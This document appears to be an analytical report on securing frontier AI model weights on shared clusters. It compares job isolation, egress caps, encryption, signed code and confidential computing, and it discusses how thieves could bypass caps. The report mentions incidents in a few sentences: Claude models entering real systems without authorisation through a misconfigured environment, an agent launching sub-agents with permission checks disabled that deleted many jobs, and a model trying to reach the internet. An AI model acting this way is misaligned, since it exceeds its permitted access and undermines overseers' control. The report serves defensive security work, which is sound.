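Supercomputer centres have shared machines among researchers for decades. NIST's guidance for them, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a supercomputer into four zones by function: access, management, computing and storage. It strongly recommends several physical networks, including one that only administrators can use, which helps keep ordinary jobs away from the control plane. But an experiment and a frontier training run would both be in the computing zone, so the zones alone put no boundary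 between them.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft set of controls to go with that guidance, adds some separation inside the computing zone. Users may reach only the hosts that the scheduler has assigned to them, and operators should clear accelerators before the next user gets them. The draft also says that a list of permitted programs may be impractical where users write their own software. The SL5 draft's rule for enclaves is almost the reverse, and NIST's caution suggests that the rule would cause a lot of work in a research organisation. NIST released the final version, with 60 controls adapted to supercomputers, on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026).

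Guo and colleagues give two warnings that apply to all three options. Depending on the configuration, someone with root on one computing host may effectively have root on all of them. On most supercomputers, the hosts themselves enforce file permissions, so a rogue machine that can mount a file system controls all the data on it. The weights therefore need a file system that experiment hosts cannot mount.

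MIT Lincoln Laboratory separates users instead of jobs or classes. Prout and colleagues argue that the usual coarse zones don't scale to thousands of users and project groups, because they don't separate people within a zone. They also note that a commercial storage product built for such zones is no longer sold.

The laboratory could have given every job its own hosts, but that wastes capacity when somebody runs many small jobs. Suppose a researcher tries 200 settings of a small model, each on one GPU, and every host has eight GPUs. The runs would occupy 200 hosts and leave seven-eighths of the GPUs idle, whereas they would fit on 25 hosts if one user's jobs could share them.

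Separating users has already stopped at least one leak, when hiding each user's processes protected the laboratory from a flaw in Slurm before anyone had announced it. Separation also takes less computing time than some other defences. Prout and colleagues report that patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two well-known processor flaws, slowed systems by 15 to 40 percent. But some users find it bureaucratic to ask staff for an approved group before they can share files.

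But separating jobs by user is too coarse to protect frontier weights. The laboratory's rules don't separate a researcher's careless experiment from the same researcher's job on the weights, and the scheduler might put both on one host. A developer that copied these rules would have to give researchers who work on the weights a second account for that work.

### A cluster of 1,000 hosts

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 hosts in a cluster hold frontier weights, and an attacker has compromised an experiment that runs on eight of the other 700.

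Suppose that separating jobs by class gives the developer four pools: 200 hosts for frontier training and inference, 100 for evaluation and interpretability, 400 for reviewed jobs without weights, and 300 for unreviewed experiments. The table shows how many hosts the attacker can open a connection to, including those already compromised, if every boundary works.

| Arrangement | Reach of a compromised experiment | Hosts with weights among them | Reach of a compromised job that holds weights |
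|---|---|---|---|
| No internal boundary | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| One boundary around the weights | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Four classes | 300 | 0 | 200 or 100 |
| A boundary around every job | 8 | 0 | Its own hosts |

All three options keep the experiment away from the weights. Finer separation among the other 700 hosts helps only indirectly, mainly by keeping credentials out of the attacker's reach. Suppose one host in 1,000 has an exposed administrator credential and the attacker can search every host within reach. The chance of finding at least one credential is 50 percent with 700 hosts, 26 percent with 300 and under 1 percent with eight. The figures for the larger groups are too high, because an attacker can't always read the files on a host it can contact. But the difference is large enough to make finer boundaries worthwhile if they take little effort.

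The last column matters less than it may seem, because an attacker who compromises a job holding the newest model already has access to the weights they want. Separating that job from other frontier jobs protects only the models it doesn't hold.

### An urgent request from the interpretability team

Suppose a newly trained model behaves strangely, and the interpretability team wants to study it that day on 16 hosts. Assume that experiments last six hours on average and that fully cleaning a host, including a reboot and a firmware check, takes half an hour.

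With a boundary around every job, the scheduler can use any 16 free hosts. Once somebody has approved the team's access to the checkpoint, the job can start after the half-hour clean. This option is the fastest but the least reassuring, because it puts the weights on 16 more hosts that were running experiments the same morning. The developer relies on the clean to remove anything an intruder left there.

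With classes, the job has to run in a pool that holds weights. If 16 hosts there are free, the team can start as soon as a colleague has reviewed its code. If not, the developer has to pause another job or bring in hosts from the experiments, which could take several hours because the experiments have to finish first. The developer will be tempted to waive the rules for this job. A better plan is to keep 16 hosts in reserve. That would cost about $3.4 million a year at the $3 an accelerator-hour assumed earlier. The reserve can run long evaluations until it is needed, if the developer is willing to interrupt them.

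A weight enclave would slow the team down most, because the team can't easily borrow hosts from outside the enclave and each code change must be tested and signed. Interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to try next. If every signature took an hour, a researcher who normally tries 20 variations in an eight-hour day could try at most eight.

The team could avoid some of this by developing its methods on a smaller model outside the enclave. The developer could also sign a general tool once and let researchers change its settings, such as which layer's activations to record. But the more flexible the tool becomes, the closer it gets to letting them run arbitrary code, and then the signature protects very little.

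### What each option costs

Most published estimates of the efficiency lost to isolation are vague. Google reports that small isolated pools have a negligible effect on how fully it uses its machines, but that several large ones may reduce utilization significantly. Neither of its two accounts gives a percentage for this loss, but both say that sandboxing can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the job and the sandbox. Cisco, which sells equipment for sharing GPUs, argues that dedicated clusters can leave one group's GPUs idle while another group waits in a queue.

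In the 1,000-host example, suppose the jobs that need weights use 240 of their 300 hosts on average. The 60 idle hosts would cost about $12.6 million a year. If reviewed jobs without weights could fill 45 of them, as hardened jobs fill spare capacity at Google, 15 would stay idle, at a cost of about $3.2 million a year. The SL5 draft keeps work that doesn't need the weights out of the enclave, so a developer following it could fill idle hosts only with more work that does.

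More pools mean more idle hosts, because a busy pool can't use a quiet pool's spare hosts. If a single shared pool needs 40 spare hosts to cope with peaks, four equal pools, one for each class of job, would need about 20 each, or 80 in all, assuming their peaks are unrelated.

A boundary around every job avoids this, but it has drawbacks if hosts move freely between experiments and frontier jobs. With a full half-hour clean after each six-hour experiment, about 54 of the 700 experiment hosts would be out of use at any moment, which would cost about $11 million a year. Jobs would also start half an hour later unless clean hosts were waiting. Clearing only the accelerators' memory would cost about $1.2 million a year if it took three minutes, but it would not remove malware from the firmware. Guo and colleagues recommend cleaning hosts between jobs and say that operators must balance this against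 keeping the machines in use.

Mistakes also become more likely as the number of boundaries grows. If each experiment uses eight hosts, the cluster starts about 320 experiments a day, or 118,000 a year. If the software sets one boundary in 10,000 wrongly, it makes about 12 mistakes a year, some of which could connect an experiment to a job with weights. A boundary around the weights that changes once a week would fail about once in 19 years, even if people got one change in 1,000 wrong. Fixed access lists on switches can't replace the automation because, as Cisco points out, they don't keep up with jobs that move between hosts. A bug in the automation is more dangerous than a single wrong boundary, since it could open every boundary at once.

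The cost of the engineering work is harder to estimate. Isolating individual jobs on Isambard-AI's fabric required custom network software. Czapiński and Wolafka name 18 people, including themselves, who worked on the rings, and Google already had its own scheduler and system for checking code. The two describe the remaining maintenance cost as minimal, but few AI developers can spread the initial work over as many machines as Google. An enclave needs less scheduling software but more construction, and the SL5 draft concentrates on buildings and hardware because developers have to plan them years ahead.

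Slowing research may be the largest drawback of all, and nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. It mostly affects people who need to run new code on frontier weights. At Google they would wait for a code review, and with an enclave they would wait for a signature. A boundary around each job hardly delays anyone, because nobody has to check what the code does.

### One firm boundary, with cheaper ones inside

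A developer can combine these approaches. It should first set up the boundary around the weights, with its own hosts, file system and fabric manager, because this is the only boundary whose failure exposes the weights directly. It can then give every job on either side its own identity, its own directories and an automatic partition, none of which requires extra machines. If the software gets a boundary between two experiments wrong, those experiments are connected, but the weights are still behind their own boundary.

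This arrangement also greatly reduces the capacity lost to cleaning. Only hosts that cross the outer boundary need full cleaning, while the rest can just have their accelerators cleared. If 30 hosts crossed each week and each was offline for half a day, the cluster would lose about 0.2 percent of its capacity.

More classes are worth adding when jobs within one of these two need very different rules. The weights pool is the clearest case. Frontier training and inference can run only signed code, since their code changes relatively slowly. Interpretability researchers could run new code in a smaller pool that holds only the model under study and strictly limits what leaves. That would relax the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding and put another copy of the weights within reach of a compromised researcher. The faster research is probably worth that risk against a criminal group, but a developer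 that expects the strongest states to attack has more reason to keep the ban.

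## Would the same effort protect the weights better elsewhere?

Separating jobs doesn't stop an attacker inside a job that holds the weights, such as a malicious package, a bribed researcher or a thief with a researcher's login. The developer can at least partly protect against these attackers by limiting how fast data leaves, keeping fewer copies of the weights, encrypting stored weights and controlling who gets the keys, running only signed code beside the weights, or using accelerators whose memory the host can't read. Limiting how fast data leaves is probably the best of these measures, but it needs at least one internal boundary to work.

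### How long a 2-terabyte model takes to leave

Egress limits exploit the size of frontier weights, which are much larger than most secrets. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the time a thief needs to copy it.

| Outbound rate per second | Whole model | Model compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
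| 10 megabits | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 46 days |

The first rate is about the speed of a single fast port on the fabric. The others are possible caps, and defenders who react more slowly need a lower one. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began to stop the evaluation more than five and a half hours after the alert. By then, a thief with a 1-gigabit connection would have finished copying the model. The University of Bath took its supercomputer offline about ten days after the attack began. In that time, a 10-megabit cap would have kept a thief from copying the whole model, but not a compressed version. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, so none of the caps in the table would have been low enough.

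RAND's option of capping transfers at 1 percent of the weights' size per year would allow about 5 kilobits a second for this model, 200 times less than the 1-megabit cap in the last row. Even the 1-megabit cap has some value against a patient thief, because the model would be six months old by the time the thief had copied it.

A cap works however the attacker reached the weights, so it is also a good answer to the objection about cluster credentials. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. If nobody can change the cap remotely, a stolen administrator's login doesn't help the attacker.

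Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary" limits on outbound data, which were among more than 100 security controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The controls were part of ASL-3, its stricter standard for models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish copying out the weights before someone noticed. Setting up the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

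### When a cap fails

The thief can shrink the weights before sending them out. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding it to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. With enough time on the accelerators, the thief could also train a smaller model to imitate the large one. Sending a 50-gigabyte imitation out under a cap of 1 megabit per second would take under five days.

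A cluster may have several exits. Ten exits, each capped at 1 megabit per second, let out 10 megabits per second together, so the theft takes 18.5 days instead of 185. A developer also can't cap an exit it doesn't know about, and a misconfiguration can create one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment gave Claude models internet access, and they got into real computer systems without authorisation.

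A network cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, including one of the encrypted drives that the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires for large transfers. The security of the weights on those drives depends on the encryption keys and the people who approve the transfer.

The hardest case is a system whose normal output is as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the output, and say that a developer needs other controls where it isn't. A public service can easily break this assumption. Suppose one sends its users 1 terabyte of text a day and has a daily cap of 2 terabytes to allow for busy periods. A thief who uses only the spare capacity can take the 2-terabyte model in two days without delaying anyone's answers. Using all of the capacity would take one day, but users would stop getting answers and the staff would notice.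 The gap between the cap and normal traffic therefore matters more than the cap alone.

A training run's outbound data is much easier to cap because it consists of little besides logs and summaries. For other jobs, the draft suggests processing results before they leave, for instance by sending a model's answers without its reasoning. A highly capable model could also write just the plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside could run it.

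### Why the cap needs an internal boundary

Suppose a cluster regularly copies research data to other sites at 10 gigabits a second. A cap on traffic leaving the whole cluster can't be lower than that, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes. If the developer puts the weights and the jobs that need them inside their own boundary, the cap on traffic leaving that boundary can drop to 1 megabit a second while the experiments keep their fast connection.

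The inner cap is useless if a host inside the boundary can still reach an experiment host over the fabric. An attacker who controls both could move the weights across in 40 seconds and send them out through the experiments' exit. A file store that both sides can write to creates the same problem.

The invented figures from the earlier example show how much the two measures depend on each other. The attacker had a 0.31 chance of reaching the weights, or 0.24 with the fabric isolated, and then a 0.50 chance of getting a copy out. Suppose a cap lowers the 0.50 to 0.10, but only if the fabric is isolated, because otherwise the attacker sends the copy by a route the cap doesn't cover.

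| Chance of theft | No egress limit | Egress limit around the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric open | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fabric isolated | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In this example, the cap alone doesn't reduce the risk and isolation alone reduces it only a little, but together they remove most of it. A single boundary around the weights is enough, because separating experiments from one another doesn't let the developer lower the cap any further.

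### Fewer copies

Job isolation protects the copies a developer knows about. Deleting copies also helps with forgotten ones, such as a checkpoint on a cluster the company no longer uses. A training run that saves its weights every hour for 60 days writes 1,440 checkpoints. Keeping the last three and one from each week would leave about 12.

If each checkpoint had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure would be 76 percent with 1,440 checkpoints and about 1 percent with 12. The real difference is probably smaller because most checkpoints from one run share a directory and its permissions. But deleting the extra checkpoints takes so little effort that the developer should do it anyway.

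RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had given its model to outside researchers and Mistral had given its to a customer, so isolating jobs on their own clusters would not have prevented either leak.

Giving fewer people a copy is harder than deleting old checkpoints, although RAND points out that most uses don't require unrestricted access to the full weights. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait, which takes little effort and can help catch an insider or a thief with a stolen login.

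Serving customers requires more copies of the weights, since every group of accelerators that answers requests needs its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) relays the company's warning that new capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways to misuse its models.

### Encrypted storage and control of the keys

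With encrypted storage, the developer keeps the key to each checkpoint in a separate service. A job that needs the weights sends this service its identity and, on suitable hardware, a signed record of the software it is running. The service checks what it receives against a list of approved jobs before releasing the key.

Encrypting the stored weights protects against a stolen drive, a storage administrator and a checkpoint left in an open directory, none of which job isolation fully covers. If each model has its own key, the developer can destroy that key when it retires the model, which makes every leftover encrypted copy unreadable. Dual authorization works well with this because releasing a key is a single event that two people can approve.

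Encryption stops protecting the weights once a job receives the key. A thief with the right researcher's login can request the key in the normal way unless the key service also checks the job's software and hardware. A stolen key is small enough to get through any realistic egress limit, but the thief would still have to move the 2 terabytes of encrypted weights. Encrypted files don't compress, so the thief would have to decrypt the weights inside the cluster to shrink them.

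OpenAI has moved in this direction since July. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints, has tightened access to them, and paused jobs that didn't meet its new safeguards until they did. It doesn't explain where decryption takes place. Under an earlier OpenAI proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto a GPU, and only authorised GPUs could decrypt them.

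### Signed code beside the weights

Requiring signed code addresses the malicious package more directly than the other measures. It also stops researchers with access from running a quick script to copy a checkpoint elsewhere. But a signature doesn't make code safe if the review before it missed a problem, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler problem, which they call a composition attack. One approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might write a block to the output. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the host could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, uses firmware to check that operations run in an approved sequence. Developers could instead combine many operations into one larger program and verify that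 it can't leak anything. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's software more complicated.

Judging by Anthropic's published controls, this is far from normal practice. In the company's February 2026 risk report, the rule that only approved software may run covers employees' devices but does not list accelerators. Anthropic says in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that people review the large majority of significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure before it enters the company's shared codebases, but only some research code. Signing the development and infrastructure code would add little work, since people already review most of it, but signing all research code would slow people down much more.

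### Accelerators that shut out the host

Job isolation doesn't stop an attacker with root on a frontier host from reading the memory of its accelerators. Confidential computing, the technology behind the evaluators' enclaves, is designed to protect the weights even from that attacker. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting them. The accelerator then encrypts whatever it sends back before restoring access.

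Commercial accelerators don't fully achieve this yet. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor's protection could expose the accelerator too. They also report that the manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against, which would include a technician opening the machine and probing its connections.

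The draft calls for chips that can detect tampering and perhaps erase their contents in response, and for encryption on the links between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them has to approach the manufacturers while they are still designing the chips.

NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack. This is technically demanding because the encryption has to keep up with the traffic between the rack's accelerators. According to VentureBeat, that traffic can reach 260 terabytes a second, twice as much as in a Blackwell rack. This is equivalent to moving 130 copies of a 2-terabyte model every second.

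NVIDIA's figure for the slowdown, under 5 percent, predates Blackwell. A 5 percent slowdown would cost about $3.2 million a year for the 300 hosts in the earlier example. The cost could be quite different for a large training run, because its accelerators exchange data at every step and all of that traffic needs encrypting.

Confidential computing is more established for answering users' requests. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run versions of it, mainly to keep users' data private from the company that hosts the model. It adds that this also helps protect the weights, but users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, among others. VentureBeat cites a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium in which 75 percent of organisations were adopting the technology, though most of those were only running pilots and just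 18 percent of all organisations had it in production. The consortium promotes confidential computing, so its figures may overstate adoption.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists where progress would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, but neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. Network segmentation and egress limits weren't in the top ten for importance, perhaps because the survey asked where the field needs to advance and developers can already buy the equipment for both. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, but this gives them no obvious reason to favour confidential computing.

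### What developers say they do

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights, including egress limits, approval by a second employee and "isolation between environments of different sensitivity levels". The last of these describes separation between a few classes of environment, not a boundary around each job. Another control rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. That should stop a thief who uses a stolen token from outside the approved locations. It would help less against an intruder inside an experiment's job, who may already be at an approved location.

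Anthropic's controls are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not states with novel attacks or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which can include ordinary researchers. The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes that the company keeps even its promise to protect against corporate espionage teams and basic insider risk.

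The August risk report lists the same ten controls, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether segmentation is one of the six. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

The report on Mythos Preview contains the clearest evidence that Anthropic separates machines inside its clusters. If two machines are not supposed to exchange traffic, Anthropic runs an automatic test to check that they can't. This is a sensible precaution, given how often Nanos and colleagues found faulty partitions at cloud providers. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that the sandboxes for training and evaluation may sometimes have configuration errors that would let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape.

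A later incident involved the identity layer. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deleting agent meant to remove only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because nobody was monitoring those agents. Giving that agent an identity that could delete only its own jobs would have limited the damage even without monitoring.

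Anthropic is also testing much stricter separation. In May it said in its roadmap that it doubted fully isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow its work, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It has not given figures for the slowdown, and it put little effort into comparably strict physical security.

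OpenAI also mentions internal separation, but gives less detail about how it works. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists network segregation among OpenAI's 2024 controls. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* adds that outbound traffic could go only to approved destinations. This restriction limits where data can go but not how much can leave, so a thief who controlled an approved destination could still receive the weights quickly.

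OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "stricter isolation" and checkpoint encryption for Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, sandboxed execution and restricted access to networks and tools. Neither describes partitions on the cluster's network fabric.

Google separates workloads internally using workload security rings, and it has explained this separation more fully than either company has explained its own. The rings cover Google's data centres in general, and the published accounts don't explain how Google DeepMind protects its Gemini weights.

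The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and a control's strength is hard to judge from its name. For example, an egress limit could be 1 megabit or 100 gigabits a second.

### Ranking the measures

In the table, 1 marks the most useful measure against each threat, and a dash marks a measure that gives little or no direct help. An asterisk marks an entry that is based partly on evidence from incidents. The other entries are judgements based on how the measures work.

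| Measure | Compromised experiment | Malicious package beside the weights | Insider who may read the weights | Outside evaluator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary around the weights | 1* | – | –* | 1 |
| A boundary around every job | 5 | – | – | 4 |
| Egress limit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer copies | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Encrypted storage with controlled keys | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| Signed code beside the weights | – | 2* | 3 | – |
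| Accelerators that shut out the host | – | – | 5 | 3 |

Only three of the 28 entries have an asterisk, and the evidence for those is thin. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a model's direct attempt to reach the internet, which supports ranking a boundary first against compromised experiments. The attacks on LiteLLM support ranking signed code second, since pinned versions helped in March but signatures didn't in October. Ding's theft at Google supports the dash for a boundary against insiders.

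The evaluator column applies when the evaluator's code runs outside the boundary and receives only activations. If the code loads the weights itself, the malicious-package column applies instead. Accelerator protection ranks low against insiders in general, but it would rank near the top against an administrator with root on a frontier host, because few other measures stop that person from reading memory.

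### The case for isolating the fabric first

Even given this table, a developer could reasonably begin with the fabric. The egress limit ranks first against two threats, and it depends on a boundary that includes the fabric. An open fabric connection could also move the whole model in 40 seconds, too fast for any security team to respond.

Timing is another good reason. Current equipment supports partitions, while accelerators with full memory protection are years away. A developer can give the weights their own fabric fairly easily while building a cluster, but changing the network later may interrupt training. In October Anthropic added goals for data-centre and platform security because it is building more of its own data centres and running more directly on physical machines. A company at that stage should settle the fabric's layout before it installs the hosts.

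This argument supports one boundary around the weights, not a separate partition for every experiment. On an existing cluster where many people can read the checkpoints, fixing the permissions and deleting old copies should still come first. If the frontier hosts already have a separate network fabric and file store, engineers should work on the egress limit next.
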